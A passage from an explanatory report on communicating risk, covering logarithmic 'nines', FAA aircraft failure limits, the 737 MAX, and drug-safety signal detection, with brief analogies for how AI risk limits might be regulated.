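*Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), an earlier report on the survey by Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, describes showing ecologists tables as well as graphs. Some of these gave the logarithms themselves, so that −1, 0 and 1 stood for 0.1, 1 and 10. One question asked whether an animal population at the edge of its habitat was positive, zero or negative. With linear scales 92% answered correctly, but with logarithmic ones only 43% did. A population is positive even when its logarithm is 0 or negative, because a logarithm of 0 means a population of one and a negative logarithm means a smaller population. Tables of logarithmic data were clearer than graphs on some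 questions and less clear on others, so the ecologists had trouble with both formats.

Readers can make the same mistake with log-odds. A system with zero log-odds of safety fails half the time, but a reader could easily take the zero to mean no safety or no risk. Nines are easier to read in this respect because zero nines means certain failure.

In the second study, Sutherland and colleagues researched flood risk using the levels in Britain's National Risk Register. The register sorts risks into five levels of likelihood, with risks at each level about five times as likely as those one level below. A level 4 risk is therefore about 25 times as likely as a level 2 risk, not twice as likely. Like nines, the levels form a logarithmic scale written in whole numbers.

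Sutherland and colleagues recruited 1,273 people in Britain for their second experiment. Some saw the risk levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups learned that each level was five times the last, and both had a guide to the probabilities. On 18 questions about comparing risks, the first group averaged 7.6 correct answers and the second averaged 10.4, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could read almost directly from the labels. Most of the gap remained when the researchers left those questions out.

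The gap also appeared among people who read the risks in sentences instead of on a chart, with averages of about 7 and 10. This is the best evidence here that a single logarithmic number can mislead people even without a graph. The plain labels were slightly better for looking up a risk, and more people preferred them (42% to 35%). A regulator who asked the public which labels they liked might therefore choose the ones people understood less well.

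A reader who makes the same mistake with nines would think that five nines is only a little better than three, when it means one-hundredth as many failures. Nines may be easier to understand than the register's levels, because each added nine cuts failures by a factor of ten and people can picture the digits in 99.9%. But a legal limit could reach readers without the explanation and guide that everyone in the experiment had, which may make nines harder to understand.

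The explanation of a scale sometimes gets lost when others reuse the scale. A commenter on Tao's original blog post described how safety engineers score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. An old American military standard defined each likelihood category, from "frequent" (above 20%) to "remote" (0.1% to 1%) and below. According to the commenter, many later manuals omit these definitions, which makes extreme risks look more manageable than they are.

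### How people weigh probabilities

Even a reader who understands a probability may not give it proportionate weight. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four-fifths took the sure gain. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, making the choice a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Now 65% preferred the larger prize. The ratio between the two probabilities had not changed, but the first option was no longer certain.

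This extra weight on certainty applies to dangers as well. Kahneman and Tversky describe a game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both cut the risk of death by 16.7 percentage points. Removing the last bullet counts the same as removing any other in percentage points, but is an infinite improvement in nines or log-odds, and people's preferences fall between the two. A promise to "eliminate" a harm is therefore likely to attract more support than a cut of the same number of percentage points that leaves some risk.

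The other finding seems at first to favour log-odds. In *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (2012), Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney compared the probabilities people perceive, or act on, with the true ones. When they converted both to log-odds, the relationship was close to a straight line. *Dissecting Bayes* gives their formula, which in the notation used here is

log-odds(perceived) = γ × log-odds(true) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p<sub>0</sub>)

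Here p<sub>0</sub> is the probability value that people perceive correctly, and γ (gamma) measures the distortion. When γ is 1, there is no distortion. When it is below 1, people overestimate probabilities below p<sub>0</sub> and underestimate those above it. For example, if γ is 0.5 and p<sub>0</sub> is 50%, a true risk of 1% feels like 9% and one of 0.01% feels like 1%, so a hundredfold reduction feels like roughly a ninefold one.

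Distortion varies between people and between tasks. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* found that most of its 22 participants overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones, but a few did the reverse. *Individual differences in the perception of probability* notes that the usual direction also depends on the task. People tend to err towards 50% when they estimate a frequency they have observed, and away from 50% when they turn a written proportion into a picture.

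Zhang and Maloney's result suggests that equal steps in log-odds may correspond to fairly regular steps in how people perceive probability. It does not show that people can read log-odds, because the straight line appears only after a researcher converts their answers to log-odds. Similarly, human hearing is roughly logarithmic, but few listeners could say what an increase of three decibels means. The experiments with ecologists and flood risks give little reason to expect that the public could learn to read "a log-odds of 4".

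### Is "ten times safer" enough?

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Tao's nines are meant to help people who struggle with numbers but need a long explanation first. One commenter suspected that many people do not know that each step on the Richter scale is a tenfold increase, and suggested saying "ten times safer" instead of "an extra nine of safety". Another preferred to say that a risk had tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, and thought fractions of a nine would be especially hard to interpret.

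Some comments were favorable. The commenter who suggested "ten times safer" also liked how "two nines of safety" makes safety sound like a product that people could make or buy. The same commenter pointed out that ratios are awkward for events that can happen only once, because it is hard to imagine humanity dying out on one Earth in six. Another commenter welcomed nines as a unit and would have liked log-odds even better, but thought it would be harder to persuade people to use them.

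Tao answered a similar challenge in the comments on his own post, *Nines of safety*, by repeating that percentages change their meaning with context. People happily use weather forecasts that are wrong 25% of the time (0.6 nines), but most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines). Success rates of 98% and 99% also look alike, although a 98% rate means twice as many failures.

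This is a stronger argument against percentages than against ratios such as "ten times safer", since a ratio already shows that 99% is twice as safe as 98%. Tao's own examples also show that how good a given number of nines is depends on context, since three nines would be superb for a weather forecast and terrible for a flight. When another reader asked how his view fitted with expected cost, Tao agreed that going from 98% to 99% survival prevents the same number of deaths as going from 50% to 51%.

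"Ten times safer" describes a change in risk without stating the level. It applies equally to a system whose failure rate falls from 50% to 5% and to one whose rate falls from 0.01% to 0.001%. A legal limit has to state a level, which both "five nines" and "10 failures per million conversations" do. The second format also specifies the unit of exposure and requires no logarithm. An analyst can still convert the count to nines when adding up the effects of several barriers.

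One reader asked Tao how well the public could adapt its intuition to a logarithmic scale, but he did not reply. Another reader reported hearing from the statistician David Spiegelhalter that micromorts, though a linear unit, were not used as widely as he had hoped.

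## Setting a limit before approval: aircraft certification

Aviation regulators write their strictest safety limit in words and give engineers the number separately. A failure that would cause a catastrophe in a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer has to show this before the FAA approves the design, just as an AI developer would have to if a regulator required systems to meet a risk limit before release.

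The number comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B after the regulation it explains. The circular covers an aircraft's equipment and systems, such as flight controls and electronics. It is not binding, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply with the regulation.

### Severity classes and their limits

A manufacturer lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail, then sorts these "failure conditions" by how bad their effects would be. The worse the effects, the lower the probability has to be:

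| Class | Typical effects | Permitted probability in words | Limit per flight hour | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
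| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | 9 |

Failures that don't affect safety have no limit, and the FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor ones.

The FAA writes the limits as powers of ten, from 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup>. The circular doesn't use nines, but each step up in severity adds two nines to the limit. On a percentage scale, the hazardous and catastrophic limits are 0.00001% and 0.0000001%, and few readers would notice that the second is a hundred times stricter than the first.

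The classes follow expected harm only loosely. A failure that could kill one passenger may count as hazardous, but one that could kill two is catastrophic, and its limit is a hundred times stricter. Canada's regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the regulation, the FAA refused because the change would depart from established practice and the European definition. For two or more deaths, the limit is the same however many people are on board. An AI regulator that copied these classes would set the same limit for an accident that kills two people and a pandemic that kills millions.

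The FAA defines each of its probability words by the life of a fleet, but Anthropic's "very unlikely" has no such definition. Nobody expects an "extremely improbable" failure in the whole life of all aircraft of a type, while an "extremely remote" one may happen a few times. The FAA's numerical limits match these definitions. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in total, a failure at the catastrophic limit would happen 0.06 times on average, and one at the hazardous limit six times.

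"Extremely remote" used to mean what "extremely improbable" means now, and the FAA notes that two older aircraft regulations still use it in that sense. The limit it refers to can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on the regulation.

The FAA also stops manufacturers from averaging a brief risk over a long flight. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a probability of 1 in 100 million per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 1 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA instead divides the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the limit.

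### Where one in a billion comes from

The number dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted to keep severe accidents from this cause below one per 10 million flight hours.

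At first, this was a limit on all catastrophic failure conditions together. The regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

In nines, this is 6 + 1 + 2 = 9. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, in the first version of its circular.

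Dividing a limit this way works even if the failures are related, but it depends on the number of conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, could have one severe accident per million hours from its systems alone, which is the rate the British regulators had started from for all causes combined.

If a hundred conditions were all at their limits, the fleet that flies 60 million hours would have six severe accidents on average, even though any particular condition would be unlikely to occur.

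The FAA says the values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed using them together with the surrounding engineering rules have been acceptably safe in service. This record supports using the values with those rules, but does not show that the values would work without them.

### Why meeting the number is not enough

The most important of these rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a valve will fail once in a trillion hours. The valve beats the limit by three nines, but the FAA would still reject a design in which its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. The FAA makes an exception for a failure that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but the manufacturer may not use a probability to argue for the exception.

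Some in the industry want the calculation to count for more. When the FAA wrote a related rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that the rule should include them. The FAA kept them in because it judged that excluding them would reduce safety.

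The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer shows that they are independent. If one fire could destroy three hydraulic systems, their failures count as one, and the manufacturer can't add up their nines.

The limits are approximate, because data on how often components fail are rarely precise. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, the FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" it, and sometimes more. It can therefore accept a catastrophic failure condition with a calculated probability of three in a billion, or 8.5 nines. For major failures, the usual factor is two.

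A calculation that meets the limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Boeing, for example, had calculated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. This happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, which is at least 200 times the calculated rate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, later recommended that the FAA make sure manufacturers justify their assumptions and data when a design uses new technology. The 2024 circular includes guidance on this.

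### A hidden failure and a second one

Because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, the calculations mostly concern combinations of failures. Many of these include a latent failure, which nobody notices when it happens. For example, a backup valve can jam without affecting the flight until the main valve fails too.

In the circular's example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a latent failure is present, and a second failure occurs once in a million hours. If they are independent, the chance of both is

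1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

This is 3 + 6 = 9 nines. If the second failure occurred once in 100,000 hours instead, the chance that the latent failure is present could be at most 1 in 10,000, which is again 4 + 5 = 9 nines.

Manufacturers estimate the first probability by multiplying the latent failure's rate by the time between checks. If a backup valve jams once in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, that probability is 1 in 1,000. Checking the same valve every 100 hours would add one nine.

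Since 2024, the FAA has also limited each part of such a pair. The chance that the latent failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the risk of a catastrophe must be about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. A pair with two nines and seven nines would therefore not comply, even though the total is nine. In a similar example in the circular, the combined probability is one in a billion, but the design does not comply because the chance that the latent failure is present is 1 in 250.

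Before using these limits, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection, such as a monitor that detects the latent failure, would be impractical. The earlier regulations allowed the FAA to approve an aircraft that could fly with a latent failure and be one more failure away from disaster.

### What aviation does not quantify

The limits apply to equipment that stops working as intended. The FAA calls mistakes in requirements, design or software code "errors" and does not count them as failures, though they can cause failures. Engineers once found such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but complex modern systems have too many possible states for that. Testing alone would also require about three billion flight hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than one per billion flight hours.

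The FAA instead relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. Engineers check that the requirements are complete and correct, then verify that the finished system meets them. The process is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Meeting all 71 shows that the developers looked for mistakes in the ways the standard requires, but not that the software has nine nines of reliability.

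The FAA does not put a number on human error either, because it considers the rate of crew mistakes infeasible to calculate. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists judge whether a crew would notice a problem and deal with it in time. If they conclude that the warning is recognisable and the workload manageable, the safety analysis may treat the crew's response as certain.

That assumption can matter more than the rest of the calculation. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and is catastrophic only if the crew mishandles it. If one crew in 100 mishandles it, a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could mishandle it.

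The FAA leaves some other dangers out of the calculation. Manufacturers must consider external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage. Separate design rules cover engines that break apart, as one did on the DC-10 that lost all three hydraulic systems in 1989. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to estimate a probability.

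### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

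The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it. Its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. In the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to find the cause among several alarms.

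Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to a 2020 report by a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a 2012 simulator test and found the result catastrophic.

The classification made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times as high as for a catastrophic failure, a difference of four nines. It also allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor, because the ban on single points of failure applies only where the result would be catastrophic.

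The 737 MAX probably met the limit for a major failure, since that limit allows ten failures per million flight hours and the false activations are known to have occurred on only three flights. On one of them, the day before the first crash, the crew recovered and landed safely. The other two flights crashed. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, for at most 22 months. Even if all of them had flown without stopping, two crashes would be about one per 3 million flight hours, more than 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. A stricter limit for major failures would have helped less than correctly judging how pilots would respond.

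After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots about the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, which the FAA did through the 2024 circular. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if crews respond late. But manufacturers may still treat the response as certain in their analysis once the specialists are satisfied.

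AI developers could make a similar mistake when a human reviewer has to approve an agent's actions. If they assume the reviewer will catch every dangerous action, they may classify the agent's errors as minor and drop other safeguards. A test of the reviewer would have to include the pressures of real work, such as hundreds of harmless requests before the dangerous one.

### AI failures resemble design errors

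Mechanical parts wear out at different times, so engineers can observe many of them and calculate a failure rate. Every 737 MAX had the MCAS flaw from its first flight, and a false sensor reading was enough to trigger it. An AI model's flaws are more like the MCAS flaw because all copies of the model share them. How often they cause harm depends on how often the triggering inputs arrive, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

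A regulator who used "one in a billion" for AI would therefore apply the number to design errors and deliberate attacks, which aviation leaves out of its calculations. Developers can still measure moderate failure rates, because running a model on millions of test conversations costs far less than flying an aircraft for millions of hours. But a measured rate applies only to inputs like those in the test.

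Some of aviation's other rules would transfer more easily to AI. A regulator could count two copies of a model as one safeguard unless the developer shows that they fail independently. It could also set a minimum for each safeguard as well as for the total, so that a strong filter could not make up for a model that answers almost any dangerous request.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators are now working out how to approve machine learning, and the main obstacle is development assurance. Engineers can trace ordinary software from each written requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can match its millions of parameters to requirements. Testers of ordinary software also check that their tests have run all the code. In a neural network, almost any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so full coverage is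 only weak evidence of thorough testing.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a development process that adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model to the usual checks on requirements. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

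In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The paper gives no separate failure probability for AI. The evidence a developer must provide depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA also classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

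EASA is writing guidance for AI systems well before it expects to approve them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft that covers Level 3 for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. But Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any system that people cannot override before 2050. Europe's pilots' association wants people to remain the sole decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work.

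The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It warns that learning AI could adapt in ways that weaken its original safety, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports. One principle in the FAA's (2024) roadmap is to use as much existing regulation as possible. Yet the FAA acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page that safety assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

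The replacement is not finished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. In a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues propose building the safety case around a few broad properties that a system must have. A joint committee formed in 2019 is writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due by the end of December 2026.

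EASA proposes to limit how critical a machine-learning system's function may be. It would also ban learning during operation, so developers would have to retrain a system offline and document each update. Limiting criticality limits how severe a failure can be when nobody can yet show how likely it is. An AI regulator could do the same by restricting which systems an agent may control, and relax the restriction as evidence about the agent's failure rate improves.

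## Detecting harm after release: drug safety monitoring

Aircraft manufacturers must show before approval that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. Drug companies can't do this for rare side effects, because a trial with a few thousand people will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore keep looking for harm after a drug goes on sale.

Drug regulators use different scales for describing known side effects and finding new ones. To tell patients how often a known side effect occurs, they use absolute rates, sorted into bands such as "common" and "rare". To find new side effects, they search reports from doctors and patients. These reports don't show how many people took the drug, so regulators can't calculate absolute rates from them and rely on ratios and logarithms instead.

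### From "very common" to "very rare"

A 2009 guideline from the European Commission gives five labels for side effects:

| Label | Share of patients affected | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 1 or fewer |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 to 3 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3 to 4 |
| Very rare | Below 1 in 10,000 | More than 4 |

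*Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, a guideline from Croatia's drug regulator, HALMED, traces the bands to CIOMS III, an international working group on drug safety information. Each boundary is a tenth of the one before, so each label covers one nine, although the guideline doesn't use that word.

The label depends on the share of patients who had the reaction while taking the drug, not on the increase over a placebo. If 11% of patients on a drug and 10% on a placebo get headaches, headache is labelled "very common", even though the drug seems to add only one percentage point. For serious or common reactions, the guideline lets drug companies state both rates. By contrast, AI companies that judge marginal risk measure the increase over a baseline.

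The rate must cover a typical period of use, such as a week, three months or a year. Companies should also combine reactions that differ only in name. Suppose 0.4% of patients report sedation, another 0.4% somnolence and another 0.4% drowsiness. Each reaction alone would be "uncommon", but together they affect 1.2% of patients, which is "common". An AI developer could similarly make a failure look rarer by splitting it into several categories.

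If nobody in the trials had a particular reaction, the company bases the frequency label on the highest rate compatible with the data. With no cases among 3,600 patients, that is about 1 in 1,200, so the label is "rare" rather than "very rare". If the data can't support an estimate, the label is "not known". The guideline also bars general reassurances such as "well tolerated".

### How patients read the labels

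Berry, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues tested how the public interprets these labels. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* describes one of their studies, in which 268 adults judged all five labels for an imaginary throat or ear medicine. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* summarises four experiments in which more than 750 people substantially overestimated risks described in words compared with risks given as numbers.

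The errors were large among 120 patients taking statins. Some saw a label and others saw the equivalent number:

| Label | Official band | Average estimate from the label | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% to 10% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The average estimate for "rare" was at least 180 times too high. When the risk was given as a number, the average was still at least 21 times too high. These averages may exaggerate the typical reader's mistake, because a few very high guesses raise the average a lot when the right answer is close to zero.

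Numbers also did better in later experiments, though by a smaller margin. Among 187 people, absolute frequencies improved accuracy for two of four side effects, and a study of 134 people found the same for the cancer drug tamoxifen. Another experiment found that the recommended wording affected what people intended to do about an over-the-counter medicine.

Overestimating the risk that a label describes may not make people expect the side effect themselves. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations*, a survey of adults in England, found little or no link between the two. Much of the other research uses hypothetical situations. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies and found that even those with real patients mostly used them.

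Defining a word in a guideline doesn't help much if readers see only the word. If an AI regulator defined "rare" as below 1 in 1,000, the public might still take it to mean 1 in 5.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected side effects to large databases. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one called EudraVigilance. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden screens another, the World Health Organization's VigiBase. That database held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*.

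The number of reports depends on how many people took the drug, how often it harmed them and how often someone reported the harm. If 10 million people take a drug that harms 1 in 10,000 of them, and doctors report 3% of the cases, the database receives 30 reports. A drug that is a hundred times as dangerous, harming 1 in 100, also produces 30 reports if 10,000 people take it and doctors report 30% of the cases.

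For this reason, the European Commission does not let companies use reporting rates to choose a frequency label. Analysts instead use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

### Three ratios from one table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug:

| | Reports naming the reaction | Other reports | Total |
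|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** compares the reaction's share of the new drug's reports with its share of all other reports:

(30/1,000) / (200/99,000) = 14.9

The **reporting odds ratio** compares odds instead of shares:

(30/970) / (200/98,800) = 15.3

The two ratios are close because the reaction is uncommon in both groups.

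Analysts calculate a 95% interval for the odds ratio on the natural log scale, where its margin is

1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/200 + 1/98,800) = 0.39

The natural logarithm of 15.3 is 2.73. Subtracting and adding 0.39, then converting back, gives an interval from about 10.4 to 22.5. Dividing and multiplying 15.3 by about 1.48 gives the same interval.

The log scale matters most when reports are few. If the new drug had only 100 reports and three of them listed the reaction, the odds ratio would still be 15.3. Adding and subtracting a margin on the ordinary scale would give an interval from about −2 to 33, but an odds ratio can't be negative. On the log scale, the interval would be 4.8 to 49.

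The **information component** compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. The reaction appears in 230 of the 100,000 reports, so the expected number among the new drug's 1,000 is 2.3. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* gives the formula:

log<sub>2</sub>((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log<sub>2</sub>(30.5/2.8) = 3.4

The information component uses a base-2 logarithm, so each one-unit increase represents a doubling. A score of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, and a score of 3.4 means there were about 11 times as many, after the adjustment of 0.5.

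Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers of reports is called shrinkage, because it pulls results based on little data towards zero. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib* credits the method to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) shows why analysts need it. One report where 0.001 were expected and 100 reports where 0.1 were expected both give a ratio of 1,000, although the single report could easily be chance. Both score 10.0 without shrinkage, but with it the single report scores 1.6 and the hundred reports score 7.4.

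### What sets off an alert

EMA staff describe the agency's rule in Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*. A drug and a reaction trigger an alert if they meet all of these conditions in at least one of five world regions:

- The lower end of the 95% interval for the reporting odds ratio is above 1.
- There are at least five cases, or three if the drug is under additional monitoring.
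- The reaction is on a list of important medical events.

If the 100,000 reports came from one region and the reaction was on the list, the new drug would trigger an alert because its lower bound is 10.4 and it has 30 cases. The smaller example, with three cases, would trigger one only if the drug was under additional monitoring.

The lower bound only has to exceed 1, because a drug can cause a reaction without greatly increasing how often that reaction is reported. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that a higher limit could miss such reactions. It also says that the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of ratio.

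Studies such as *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* usually require the lower end of the information component's 95% interval, called IC<sub>025</sub>, to be above 0. For the new drug, IC<sub>025</sub> is about 2.8. Since 2014, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has ranked possible signals with a model called vigiRank. According to the centre's *vigiMethods*, the model combines IC<sub>025</sub> with how recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, how complete they are and whether they include a written account.

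Most alerts do not match a known side effect. Candore and colleagues applied the five-case rule to centrally approved drugs and got 30,483 alerts, of which 13.6% matched a side effect already in the product information. Lowering the minimum to three cases added 15,826 alerts but only 434 matches. Some of the unmatched alerts may point to real side effects that nobody has confirmed yet.

More reports also produce more alerts, even if they contain no useful information. Since 2017, companies and national regulators have had to report non-serious reactions in Europe to EMA. Including these reports raised the number of alerts by 5.5%. When Candore and colleagues shuffled which drug went with which reaction in them, alerts still rose by 4.4%.

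Statistical screening is useful despite its false alarms. The European Medicines Agency tested a rule based on the proportional reporting ratio on 191 products. Regulators had added 532 reactions to the product information for these drugs. *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reported that screening would have found about 54% of the problems earlier.

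### Why an alert proves no cause

The 3% in the table is a share of reports, not of patients, so an odds ratio of 15.3 does not mean that the new drug makes the reaction 15 times as likely. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* points out that an illness or another medicine could also be the cause. A drug for heart disease, for example, will attract reports of heart attacks because its users already have the disease. Publicity can prompt doctors to report one reaction more often, and two people may report the same case.

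A drug's other side effects can hide a signal. If the new drug also caused nausea and attracted 10,000 extra reports of it, the odds ratio for the first reaction would fall from 15.3 to 1.35. Its interval would run from 0.92 to 1.98, so the alert would disappear even though the drug would be no safer.

Reports about other drugs can hide a signal too. If a different product received 5,000 reports of the same reaction, the new drug's odds ratio would fall to 0.59. EMA has studied whether the large number of COVID-19 vaccine reports had this effect.

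An alert therefore only starts an investigation. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as medical journals. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to changes in the product information, 12 to routine monitoring only and one to a formal review. The committee was still assessing the other 21.

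### The 1995 pill warning

According to Hansard (1996), Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines wrote to doctors on 18 October 1995 about contraceptive pills containing gestodene or desogestrel. Three studies had found that these pills carried twice the risk of blood clots in the veins of other pills. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, later described the increase as being from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

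The risk doubled, but it rose by only 0.014 percentage points. Both rates are in the "rare" band on European side-effect labels. In nines, safety fell from 3.8 to 3.5.

Many women stopped taking the pill, although the official advice was to finish the course and see a doctor. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* cited a Bristol survey in which 12% of women stopped at once. A later report, covered by The Independent, estimated that the warning led to 30,000 extra conceptions and 10,000 extra abortions. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill, so some women who stopped to avoid a clot increased their risk.

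The doubling was real. Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills* describes a later study of a large British database that confirmed the higher risk. Pill users also had fewer clots than expected after women switched pills. The mistake was to treat "double the risk" as a measure of the size of the danger. Nobody can know how many women would have kept taking the pill if they had heard "one extra case in 7,000", but they could have used that number to compare the added risk with the risks of pregnancy.

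In The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, Kenneth Calman, then England's Chief Medical Officer, defended the warning as a matter of public health. Two years later, he and Royston proposed their risk scale, on which the clot risk rounds to 6 both before and after it doubles.

British regulators later presented the same risk as rates. *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* describes adding these rates to the product information, along with a checklist for doctors and a card for women. The European Commission's guideline also bars companies from presenting a drug's benefits as relative risks or odds ratios without absolute figures.

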